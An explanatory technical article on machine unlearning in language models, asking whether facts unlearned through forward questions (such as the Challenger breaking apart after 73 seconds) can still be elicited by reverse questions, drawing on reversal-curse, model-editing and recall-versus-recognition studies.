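# Reverse-direction questions about facts unlearned in one direction

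## Forward and reverse questions, and what unlearning changes

Machine unlearning changes a trained language model so that it stops giving out particular information, such as private data or hazardous technical knowledge, while keeping its other abilities intact. Developers typically train the model on a list of questions it should no longer answer, each of which names a person, thing or event and asks for some property of it. After this training, the model often still gives the name when given the property, even though it no longer gives the property when given the name. How often this happens depends heavily on the unlearning method.

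Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* on 25 facts about the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, using a small model from Meta's Llama family. Before unlearning, reversed questions elicited all 25 facts. After unlearning, they still elicited all 25 with one method, but only one fact with another. The questions come from the SUITE benchmark, which includes questions in both directions for each fact. For example, one question is "How many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?" and its reverse is "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?"

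### Triples and inverse relations

Researchers studying factual knowledge in language models usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. The Challenger fact becomes (Challenger, broke apart after, 73 seconds). Each relation r has an inverse, r⁻¹, which runs from the object back to the subject, so the inverse of "broke apart after" links a time to a vehicle. A forward question gives s, and its answer is o. A reverse question, which some papers call an inverse probe or a reverse query, gives o, and its answer is s. In forward-only unlearning, all the training questions are forward questions.

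The two questions correspond to two different probabilities:

$$p(o \mid s, r) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(s \mid o, r^{-1})$$

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Here, p(o | s, r) is the probability that the model answers the forward question with "73 seconds", and p(s | o, r⁻¹) is the probability that it answers the reverse question with "Challenger".

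Not every fact gives a usable reverse question. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, ran into this when they built a test for model editing, a neighbouring field in which researchers overwrite a fact instead of removing it. They sorted relations by how many objects a subject can have and how many subjects an object can have:

| Relation type | Example triple | Reverse question | Right answers |
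|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | (Paris, capital of, France) | What is the capital of France? | One |
| One-to-many | (Apple, developed, iPhone) | Which company developed the iPhone? | One |
| Many-to-one | (*The Trial*, written by, Kafka) | What did Kafka write? | Several |
| Many-to-many | (Humphrey Bogart, acted in, *Casablanca*) | Who acted in *Casablanca*? | Several |

Under a one-to-one or one-to-many relation, each object belongs to a single subject, so the reverse question has one right answer. (With Apple, the forward question is open-ended, since the company has developed many things.) Under the other two types, an open reverse question can have several right answers, so a tester learns little from it. A model that answers "What did Kafka write?" with *The Castle* is correct, but its answer does not reveal whether it still connects Kafka with *The Trial*. Xu and colleagues therefore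 asked open reverse questions only about the 25 relations in their data that were one-to-one or one-to-many. For 20 relations of the other types, they used only yes-or-no questions. This solves the scoring problem, but a yes-or-no question names both the subject and the object, so it tests recognition (confirming an answer on offer) and not recall (producing one unaided).

The relation in the Challenger fact is many-to-one in form, since two vehicles could break apart after the same number of seconds. The reverse question has one right answer only because just one space shuttle broke apart after that many seconds, and the words "which space shuttle" exclude other kinds of rocket. Much of the information that people want removed doesn't lead back to a single answer in this way. Thousands of people share a birth year, a home town or a diagnosis, so an open question based on only one of these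 has no single answer to leak.

### Unlearning by fine-tuning

The cleanest way to remove a fact would be to retrain the model from scratch on data that leave it out. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) judge unlearning against that retrained model's behaviour, but note that retraining is usually too expensive. Developers commonly fine-tune the existing model instead, training it a little further on a small amount of data with a new objective.

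The data come in two parts. The forget set holds the examples that the model should stop answering, and the retain set holds examples on which its behaviour should not change. For the Challenger disaster, the forget set would contain the question about the 73 seconds, while a question about the year of the shuttle's first flight would belong on the retain side. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, write the objective that most methods share as a weighted sum,

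$$L(\theta) = \lambda_F \, L_F(\theta) + \lambda_R \, L_R(\theta),$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L_F is a loss on the forget set, L_R is a loss on the retain set, and the two λ's set how much each counts. Training adjusts θ to make the total smaller. The methods differ mainly in what they put in for L_F and L_R.

Most of them have one design choice in common, and it matters a good deal for reverse questions: the forget loss falls on the tokens of the answer, given the question. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, a widely used benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, define the loss on a question q with answer a as

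$$\ell(q, a) = -\frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}),$$

where |a| is the number of tokens in the answer and a_{<i} denotes the answer tokens before the i-th. The question appears only to the right of the bar, as something given. Applied to the forward Challenger question, this loss measures how strongly the model predicts "73 seconds" once it has read the shuttle's name. It has no term for how strongly the model predicts "Challenger" once it has read "73 seconds".

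In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) compute the forget loss on the response alone. They compute the retain loss on every token of the retain example, including the question, because this made training more stable.

TOFU shows how easily a forget set can end up with questions in only one direction. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers per author, and instructed it to put the author's full name in the question. The answers are whole sentences that often repeat the name, as in a reply that a certain author "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". The model does predict the name in such an answer, but it does so after the name has appeared in the question and before the genre appears, so the loss still has no term for predicting the author from the genre.

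A loss tied this closely to particular questions can have narrow effects even within one direction. Krishnan and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models, of 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about some of them. They then unlearned single attributes, such as a person's employer, using only the questions. In the smallest model, gradient ascent reduced scores on the forgotten questions to well below 20 percent. The model scored much higher when completing a biography sentence with the employer, if the person's biography had appeared often in training. With training towards "I don't know", scores on completing the biographies never fell below 98 percent. These are toy models, and the biography sentences still name the person, so the experiment tests a change of wording rather than of direction. It does show that unlearning can make an answer much less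 likely after one prompt while the model can still produce it after another.

Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) write in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* that perfect unlearning would eliminate all information about the forget set, which requires more than lowering the probability of y given x. Researchers call lowering the probability "suppression" and eliminating the information "erasure".

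### What each method minimises

In the formulas below, x is a question and y is its answer, p_θ is the model being trained, and p_0 is a frozen copy of the original model. E_F and E_R are averages over the forget set and the retain set.

Gradient ascent trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely, by running ordinary training backwards:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = E_F\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

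A logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling after the answer has become extremely unlikely. Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon drifts so far from the original that it produces gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

GradDiff, short for gradient difference, adds the normal training loss on the retain set, so that the model keeps practising the answers it should still give:

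$$L_{\text{GradDiff}} = E_F\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] - E_R\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, also pushes the forgotten answer down, but with a force that fades as the answer becomes rarer than it was in the original model:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \, E_F\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

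Here β is a positive constant and ρ denotes the ratio inside the brackets. The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β). This factor equals 1 at the start, when the two models agree. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundredth as likely as it was at the start. As β approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 for any ρ, and NPO becomes gradient ascent. In practice, developers usually add a retain loss to NPO as well.

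Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method that leaves the output probabilities out of the loss altogether. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a layer of the network computes as it reads a text. In the form given by Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, the loss is

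$$L_{\text{RMU}} = E_F \left\| h_\theta(x) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \alpha \, E_R \left\| h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \right\|^2$$

In this formula, x is a whole text, h_θ(x) is its average hidden state at one chosen layer, h_0(x) is the same average in the original model, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. RMU scrambles the model's hidden states on the forget texts and keeps those on the retain texts close to the original. Dang and colleagues argue that the scrambling lowers the model's confidence in each next token, which would explain why its answers are wrong or nonsensical. The developer chooses the layer. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, a 2026 paper that uses RMU, tunes this choice separately from the choice of which layers to update. The rule about answer tokens does not strictly apply to RMU, since its loss covers the hidden states of the whole forget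 text. With a forward-only forget set, though, all of that text still puts the name before the property.

Training towards a refusal teaches the model to answer the forgotten questions with a stock phrase, y_idk, such as "I do not know the answer":

$$L_{\text{idk}} = -E_F\left[\log p_\theta(y_{\text{idk}} \mid x)\right] - E_R\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This formula doesn't include the forgotten answer. "73 seconds" becomes less likely after the Challenger question only because the refusal becomes more likely and the probabilities must sum to one.

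The direct evidence on reverse questions also involves two newer methods. PDU, from Entesari and colleagues, pushes the model towards giving every token equal probability on the forget set, while capping how much the retain loss can rise. JensUn, from Singh and colleagues, uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of distance between probability distributions, to pull answers on the forget set towards "No idea" and keep outputs on the retain set close to the original model's.

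With a forward-only forget set, none of these forget losses contains p(s | o, r⁻¹). But all of the methods change weights that the model also uses for reverse questions, so the reverse answer can still disappear as a side effect. This might happen because both directions depend on the same stored information, or because training damaged the model more broadly. A tester who sees a low score on reverse questions cannot tell which explanation is right without also testing unrelated knowledge.

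### What two consistent directions would look like

Probability theory ties the two directions of a fact together, and a small calculation makes the tie concrete. Take 1,000 entities, all equally likely to be the one in question. One of them, s₁, has a certain property with probability 0.9 according to the model, and each of the other 999 has it with probability 0.0001. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an entity with the property is s₁:

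$$p(s_1 \mid o) = \frac{0.9}{0.9 + 999 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.90$$

The equal starting probabilities of 1/1,000 cancel out of the fraction. Now suppose that unlearning pushes the forward probability for s₁ down to 0.0001, level with the rest:

$$p(s_1 \mid o) = \frac{0.0001}{1000 \times 0.0001} = 0.001$$

Given the property, all entities are now equally likely, so the reverse answer is a one-in-a-thousand guess. A model whose forward and reverse answers were consistent would therefore lose the fact in both directions, even if the unlearning training used only one.

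This happens only if the forward probability falls the whole way. If it stops at 0.1, the reverse probability is still about 0.50. If it stops at 0.01, the reverse probability is only about 0.09, but s₁ is still a hundred times likelier than any single rival. If a test takes the model's most likely answer, the model will fail the forward question and pass the reverse one, even though the two probabilities are perfectly consistent. A correct reverse answer therefore indicates an inconsistency only if unlearning has lowered the forward probability to about the level of the other entities. Few tests can show whether it has, since most record only whether the answer was right.

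Refusals further complicate this reading because the calculation treats the model's output probabilities as its beliefs about the world. A model that has learned to respond "I do not know" whenever a question mentions the Challenger gives "73 seconds" a low probability, but the time it would give if it did answer may be the same as before. In that case, its intact reverse answer would be consistent with an intact belief.

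Nothing in a real language model's training requires its answers in the two directions to agree. Language models learn by predicting the next token from the tokens before it. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from a context that contains A, whereas the reverse question depends on predicting A from a context that contains B. Because these contexts are different strings of text, a model can give "73 seconds" a high probability after one and "Challenger" a low probability after the other without breaking any rule of probability. Bayes' rule constrains the two probabilities only if both are about the same fact. Models often fail at "B is A" after training on "A is B", which researchers call the reversal curse. Forward-only unlearning also acts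 directly on only the forward direction, which is a first reason to expect that the reverse answer might survive it.

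## The view that each direction is stored separately

On this view, a language model stores the fact about the Challenger as two separate associations, one leading from the name to "73 seconds" and the other from "73 seconds" to the name. It learned each from text that put the words in that order. Forward-only unlearning weakens the first association but leaves the second, so the model can still answer the reverse question.

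Most of the support for this view comes from research on how models learn facts, which is much older and more extensive than research on how they lose them.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". GPT-3 could not have learned about these people in pretraining, its initial training on a very large body of text. The name always came before the description in 30 of the facts and after it in another 30. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases, which kept the original order.

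The researchers then asked about the one-way facts in both directions, with prompts that were not in the training data. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Order in training | Correct when the question follows that order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 percent figure is low partly because scoring required an exact match, which is harder for a long description than for a name.

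A model can also learn something without its top answer changing, so Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same data. They tested four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs. The tests therefore gave no evidence that training on "A is B" made "B is A" more likely. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right names and −10.28 for the random ones.

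More data did not help. With 40,000 training documents, the smallest model correctly answered 99.9 percent of the description-to-name questions in the trained order and none in reverse. But when the researchers put a statement into the prompt and asked for its reverse, GPT-3 was right almost every time. The model can therefore reverse a statement in its prompt, but it fails when the statement is available only through its weights.

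The same paper also tests GPT-4 on facts about real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked for a child of each parent, and GPT-4 named the celebrity in 33 percent of cases, even though they sampled ten answers per question and counted a success if any was right. (A caption in the paper gives 28 percent.) The 33 percent covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, so the gap is wider than the two percentages suggest.

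This result is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment because Berglund and colleagues did not know what was in GPT-4's training text, and its developers may have trained it to withhold personal information. But the researchers found a similar gap in Meta's Llama-1 base models, which had no such training.

### How an update can favour one direction

A language model trained on the sentence about Daphne Barrington predicts the name before seeing the description, then predicts the description from the name. The model learns the fact from the second prediction, as training changes how it processes the name to make the description more likely. This update does not make the model better at predicting the name from the description.

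Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may add information about the description to the model's representation of the name, without adding information about the name to its representation of the description. They computed the loss on every token, so the model was trained to predict the name, but the name never came after the description. Performance on reverse questions therefore depends on word order as well as on which tokens the loss covers.

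Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, worked this out mathematically for very simple models. In the simplest, each token is a vector, and a single matrix Θ holds everything the model learns. The score for token y coming after token x is

$$l(y \mid x) = x^{\top} \Theta \, y,$$

and the model turns these scores into probabilities. If each token's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the score for token j after token i is just the entry Θ_ij. The score for the reverse is Θ_ji, a different entry. Differentiating the log-probability of j after i gives

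$$\frac{\partial \log p(j \mid i)}{\partial \Theta_{ik}} = \begin{cases} 1 - p(j \mid i) & \text{if } k = j \\ -\,p(k \mid i) & \text{if } k \neq j \end{cases}$$

and zero for every entry outside row i. Training on the pair raises Θ_ij and lowers the rest of row i. The reverse score sits in row j, which doesn't change.

Real models do not give each token a dimension of its own, so their associations overlap to some extent. In the same simple model with random token vectors of length about 1, an update that adds one unit to the forward score adds roughly (x · y)² to the reverse score. In d dimensions this averages 1/d, or a thousandth of a unit if d is 1,000. Zhu and colleagues prove a related bound. For any small ε, if d is large enough, then with high probability

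$$\frac{L_{\text{rev}}(t)}{L_{\text{rev}}(0)} \;\geq\; \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

at every time t in training, where L is the training loss and L_rev is the loss on the reversed pair. With ε = 0.01, training could cut L to a thousandth of its starting value and L_rev would still be at least 93 percent of its own.

They also prove that, in a one-layer transformer, the probability of the trained answer approaches 1 while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above a uniform guess. To see whether this holds in deeper networks, they trained 24-layer models on 200 pairs of made-up tokens, 140 in both orders and 60 in only one. The models learned the training data almost perfectly, but they did no better than chance on the missing direction of the 60 pairs, and the weights for that direction stayed close to zero.

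The proofs cover only models with at most one layer and single-token names. They also start from models that have learned neither direction, whereas unlearning starts from a model that may have learned both.

### Influence functions in a pretrained model

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found a similar effect of word order in pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much a particular answer would become more likely if a given text were added to the training data, without actually retraining the model. For a text z, the estimate is roughly

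$$\text{influence}(z) \approx \nabla \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})^{\top} \, (G + \mu I)^{-1} \, \nabla \log p(z),$$

where each ∇ is a gradient with respect to the model's weights, G is a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's outputs are to changes in those weights, I is the identity matrix and μ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The influence is large when making z likelier would shift the weights in a direction that also makes the answer likelier.

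For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", the most influential training texts nearly all mentioned the office before George Washington. To test the effect of order, the researchers wrote texts about an invented president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia. Texts that put the office before the name had a high influence on the answer "Zorald Pfaff", even when reworded. Texts in the opposite order had much less influence, and it stayed the same when the researchers deleted the words about the presidency, which suggests that it came from the name alone.

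Translation showed the same pattern. When the model translated from English into Mandarin, the most influential texts mostly had English followed by Mandarin. Swapping the order of the two languages generally cut a text's influence by a factor of ten or more. In one example, influence fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin alone scored 0.020, so the English added little to the swapped text's score.

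Grosse and colleagues offer a possible reason. A transformer's lower layers build up representations of words it has already processed, and its upper layers work out the details of the words to come. In "George Washington was the first President", the lower layers process the name as input. To answer "Who was the first President?", the model must produce the name in its upper layers. Different layers have different weights, so an update to one layer's weights doesn't directly change another's.

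They present this as a hypothesis. Influence functions are also approximations that hold only for small changes around the final weights, and a model might learn to generalise across word orders in ways these approximations miss.

### Models that do learn to reverse

If the two directions are stored separately, a model that can answer both should have been trained to predict both. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this with two training methods known to reduce the reversal curse. One was masked language modelling, in which a model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The other kept ordinary next-token prediction but placed a copy of the sentence, with some words blanked out, before the full sentence. If the name is blanked out, the model reads the description in the copy and then has to predict the name in the full sentence.

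On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, masked language modelling reached 86.4 percent accuracy on reverse questions and the blanked-copy method reached 45.0 percent, while ordinary training stayed near zero. The researchers then repeated the training with one change, never hiding the name. The models still practised filling in the other words, but reverse accuracy fell to 0 percent with both methods, on this dataset and two others. Seeing words on both sides wasn't enough unless the models also practised predicting the name from the rest of the sentence.

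The study also looked for a shared representation inside the models that had learned to reverse. For 20 facts, the researchers compared the internal states from which the model produced its forward and reverse answers, and found that they were far apart. They also trained a linear classifier to tell whether the difference between two states came from a fact and its reverse or from two different facts. The classifier could not tell reversed pairs from unrelated facts with the blanked-copy method, and mostly confused them with pairs of facts about the same entity with masked language modelling. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that their results are consistent with separate entries for the two directions.

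I put less weight on this part than on the 0 percent result, because the model is about to produce a different word in each case, so its states might differ even if it drew both answers from the same stored information. The researchers also note that a linear classifier would miss a more complicated relationship between the two.

Jeon and colleagues reach a compatible result for masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks in any order and suffer much less from the reversal curse. When training hides A in "A is B", the model learns to predict A from B. In a one-layer version, this strengthens a weight from B to A that does not depend on the words' positions, so the model can reuse it to complete "B is ...". The weight from A to B is still stored separately. These models do better because their training covers both predictions, not because learning one teaches the other.

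Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the strongest counterexample in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented marriages, stating only who each woman's husband was. Reverse accuracy was near zero, as usual. They then added sentences that give no information about who married whom, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", and repeated the original facts more often. The model then named the right wife about half the time, although it had never been trained on a reversed fact.

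The effect was fragile. It reached nearly 100 percent when the names were single-token numbers but only 10 percent when they were three tokens long, and it depended heavily on a training setting called weight decay. The model also tended to answer that the wife of Bob is Bob. The plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work at all. The version that worked trained the model to predict the wife's name after the words "the wife of", which fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding. Still, the result shows that learning one direction can produce the other if the rest of the training data are right, so the separation is not a fixed property of language models.

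### From learning to unlearning

The argument also applies to unlearning because a forward-only forget set never includes the name as a target after the property. No forget loss applied to that set directly trains the model against answering "Challenger" to the reverse question.

Zhu and colleagues' simplest model stores the two directions completely separately. If the vocabulary has 800 tokens, and a name and its property score 8 with each other in each direction and 0 with everything else, each predicts the other with a probability of about 0.79. Gradient ascent on the forward pair changes only the name's row of Θ. When the forward probability has dropped to 1 in 800, the reverse probability is still 0.79, whereas a model with consistent beliefs would have lost the fact in both directions.

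Influence functions also support this view for small updates. If adding a text to the training data barely raises the probability of an answer, then a small unlearning step on that text should barely lower it. But unlearning often changes the weights much more than a small step would, and the approximation may not hold for larger changes.

The learning experiments show that training in one direction usually fails to create an association in the other, but they don't show that removing one association spares another that already exists. A model might need text in both orders to learn both directions and still use many of the same weights for them. Separate storage alone also doesn't explain why one method in the Challenger test left only one of 25 reverse answers in place. Someone who holds this view has to add that the method damaged the reverse association as a side effect.

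### Reverse tests of model editing

Model editing is a closer comparison, because it changes facts that a model has already learned. Xu and colleagues tested nine editing methods on their benchmark, BAKE. These are the results for LLaMA-3 8B on relations whose reverse question has a single answer:

| Method | How it makes the edit | Forward recall | Reverse recall | Reverse yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
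| FT | Fine-tunes the weights | 96.41% | 0.26% | 9.37% |
| MEND | Transforms the fine-tuning gradient | 84.36% | 0.52% | 7.33% |
| MEMIT | Rewrites selected layers | 97.72% | 0.19% | 28.88% |
| ROME | Rewrites one selected layer | 98.69% | 0.24% | 34.86% |
| RECT | Rewrites selected weights | 98.88% | 0.27% | 38.86% |
| AlphaEdit | Rewrites selected layers | 98.45% | 0.88% | 30.24% |
| GRACE | Adds an external memory | 98.18% | 3.89% | 40.34% |
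| WISE | Adds an external memory | 98.58% | 4.08% | 41.22% |
| IKE | Puts the new fact in the prompt | 97.99% | 51.78% | 76.83% |

AlphaEdit, which is typical of the methods that change the weights, almost always succeeds in the forward direction and almost never in reverse. IKE does far better in reverse because it leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt. GPT-3 could similarly reverse statements in its prompt. The yes-or-no scores are higher throughout, but they measure recognition, and the right answer after an edit is always "yes", so a model that editing has made more likely to answer "yes" would also score well.

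BAKE tests whether an edit creates a new reverse association, so these figures are weaker evidence than they seem that unlearning would spare the reverse answer. In one example, the edit changes "Paris is the capital of France" to "Paris is the capital of England", and the model passes if it then answers "Paris" to the reverse question, "What is the capital of England?" The equivalent test for unlearning would ask for the capital of France, to see whether the old association with Paris is still there, but BAKE doesn't include it.

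Xu and colleagues also report that the probability of the original answer to the reverse question hardly changed with any method. The original answer here is "London", which belongs to a separate, unedited fact about London, so this result is not the missing test.

An informal study comes closer. Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome*, used ROME to change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, mostly in GPT-2 and sometimes in the larger GPT-J. When a prompt named the tower, the edited model wrote as if it stood in Rome. But the edit did not create the new reverse association or remove the old one. The model completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum" and "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower".

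Separate storage predicts this pattern. In one sample, the model completed the Paris prompt with "Eiffel Tower" and then added that it was in Rome, so both associations appeared within two sentences. Thibodeau reports the same failure to reverse on many other examples, but gives only individual outputs, not success rates. ROME changes what one layer produces when it processes the subject's name, so the old answer might survive because of how this method targets names, not because of how models store facts in general.

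### Facts that the training text states in both orders

The main objection is that the model may have learned the reverse answer from different sentences. Pretraining text describes famous events in many ways. Some sentences say that the Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and others begin with the 73 seconds and then name the shuttle. Training on both kinds of sentence teaches a model both predictions. If the reverse answer survives unlearning, this may only mean that the developer unlearned what the model had learned from one kind and not the other.

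Berglund and colleagues make the related point that pretraining data often contains both orders of a fact, sometimes within a single document, which may hide the reversal curse for well-known facts. This would also explain their celebrity results, since people write about Tom Cruise's mother far more often than about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

The objection is compatible with separate storage. A supporter would say that two sets of sentences produced two associations, which is why the model could answer the reverse question before unlearning. But the objection limits what can be concluded from a famous fact. If the reverse answer survives unlearning, the reason could be how language models store all facts, or only how this fact appeared in the training text. Training on a fact many times in both orders may also link the two directions more closely than a few fine-tuning examples would.

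Invented facts would make a cleaner test, because the experimenter controls the order in which each sentence states its fact. Berglund and colleagues' third group would suit this test, since it states each fact in both orders, in separate documents. A researcher could make a model unlearn those facts in the forward direction and check whether it still answers the reverse questions, then repeat the test with different proportions of the two orders. If the directions are stored separately, reverse accuracy should depend on how much reversed text the model has seen, and forward-only unlearning should leave it roughly unchanged.

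The view makes a different prediction for obscure facts. If the training text mentions a private person only a few times, and always by name first, the model may never have learned to go from the property to the name. If it then failed the reverse question after unlearning, a tester couldn't tell whether unlearning had any effect, so the tester has to ask the question before unlearning as well.

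## The view that one stored link serves both directions

On this view, a language model stores the fact about the Challenger once, and the direction of a question affects only how easily the model can retrieve it. A model that fails a reverse question may therefore still hold the information needed to answer it. Forward-only unlearning should remove the reverse answer too if it damages the link itself, but not if it damages only the route from the name to the link.

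### Recall and recognition

The best evidence for this view comes from comparing the answers models can produce with those they can pick out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models, from a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The subject of each fact is the entity that comes first in the article. One fact concerns the Scottish band Love and Money, which the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The forward question, which they call "direct", asks for the bassist, and the reverse question asks for the band.

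Every question had two wordings, and each wording appeared both as an open question and as a multiple-choice question with four options. The models answered each version eight times. A fact counted as known in one direction if most of the answers to both wordings were right.

The researchers also checked whether a model had stored each fact. They gave it the Wikipedia passage up to where the object appears, then asked it to continue the text or answer a question about it. By this test, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent on forward questions and 74 percent on reverse questions. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse. The storage test favours forward questions, because the object is the answer to both, but the gap remained when the researchers included facts that had failed the test.

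When the models had four options to choose from, they no longer did worse on reverse questions. Nine did better on reverse questions than on forward ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model with no association from the bassist to the band should struggle with or without options. They conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

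Letting models write out intermediate steps before answering, called thinking, also narrowed the gap between forward and reverse recall in 9 of the 13 models. GPT-5's recall rose by 19 points in reverse and 12 points forward, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2. The models had no access to outside sources, so whatever produced the extra answers was already in their weights.

This doesn't show that thinking opened up a reverse link, because a model could list some Scottish bands and check who played bass in each, which needs only the forward association. Calderon and colleagues prefer the explanation that thinking helps a model find a stored fact. One reason is that, in models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that the models had not known without it, but fewer than 20 percent of the facts they had not stored. Listing and checking would produce the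 same pattern, because a model can check a candidate only if it has stored the forward fact.

### Picking the right option without a reverse link

The multiple-choice result has a similar weakness, because the options name the subject. When the model reads "Love and Money" among the options, it can recall the band's bassist and match him to the one in the question. A model that had stored the fact only in the forward direction could therefore fail the open reverse question and pass the multiple-choice version. The result shows that the models hold the fact in some form, but it is compatible with separate storage for each direction.

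A model can also eliminate wrong options. For the band question, the options were Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Friends Again appears in the question as the band the other members had left, so only three plausible answers remain.

Some reverse questions include an extra clue so that they have only one right answer. Several films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so one question asks for the film directed by Paola Cortellesi. A model that knows her films but not where they premiered could still choose *There's Still Tomorrow*. Such clues may be why nine models did better on the reverse multiple-choice questions, which would not be expected from a single link alone. The clues also make the gap on open questions more striking, since the reverse questions were harder there despite the extra help.

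*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models choose a word merely because it fits a definition. The researchers gave six open-weight models definitions and asked for the words. This resembles a reverse question because the definition describes something and the answer names it. The models could often pick out a word they had failed to produce in 21 attempts. The researchers then replaced the right word with a wrong one that fitted the definition fairly well. The models chose this substitute in 28 to 41 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. When the right word was among the options, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than the substitute. Fit therefore explains some of the recognition, but probably not most of it.

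The difficulty of the wrong options also affects recognition. Models recognised 11.2 of the English words they could not produce for every one they failed to recognise. With harder wrong options, this ratio fell to 5.7 to one.

Xia and colleagues also used a test without answer options, in which they gave a model the first letter of a word it had failed to name. In English, the success rate was 61.6 percent with this cue, compared with 11.2 percent when the model simply tried again. The same cue could test a reverse answer, for example by telling a model that the shuttle's name begins with C. But when the researchers tried it on 300 facts that were not about words, it recovered only 2.0 percent of the answers.

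The models' training text may also have stated many of these facts in both orders. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. GPT-5's reverse score of 74 percent is far above the near-zero scores that Berglund and colleagues found after training in one order. Perhaps GPT-5 has two associations for most of these facts and was trained less on the reverse one. Calderon and colleagues cannot rule this out, because they do not have the commercial models' training data.

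### Relations that a model can read from either end

A different kind of evidence would be a model in which the same stored numbers answer both questions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, found models that seem to work this way. In a bilinear relation, a matrix M_r represents the relation r, and the score for a fact is

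$$f_r(s, o) = s^{\top} M_r \, o,$$

where s and o are the model's hidden states for the subject and the object, each a list of 896 numbers in this study. The score should be close to 1 for a true fact and close to 0 for a false one. Since the score is a single number, transposing the whole expression leaves it unchanged:

$$s^{\top} M_r \, o = o^{\top} M_r^{\top} s.$$

The transposed matrix therefore represents the inverse relation. If M_husband gives a high score to Julian as Emily's husband, its transpose gives the same score to Emily as Julian's wife.

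The simple model that Zhu and colleagues analysed, in which the two directions are separate, also multiplies two vectors through a matrix. The difference lies in how a model uses the matrix for the reverse question. Suppose that

$$s = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad o = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The forward score sᵀMo is 1. For the reverse question, Zhu and colleagues' model would compute oᵀMs, which is 0, while a model that uses the transpose would compute oᵀMᵀs, which is 1. In the transpose model, changing the single 1 in M to 0 would erase the fact in both directions.

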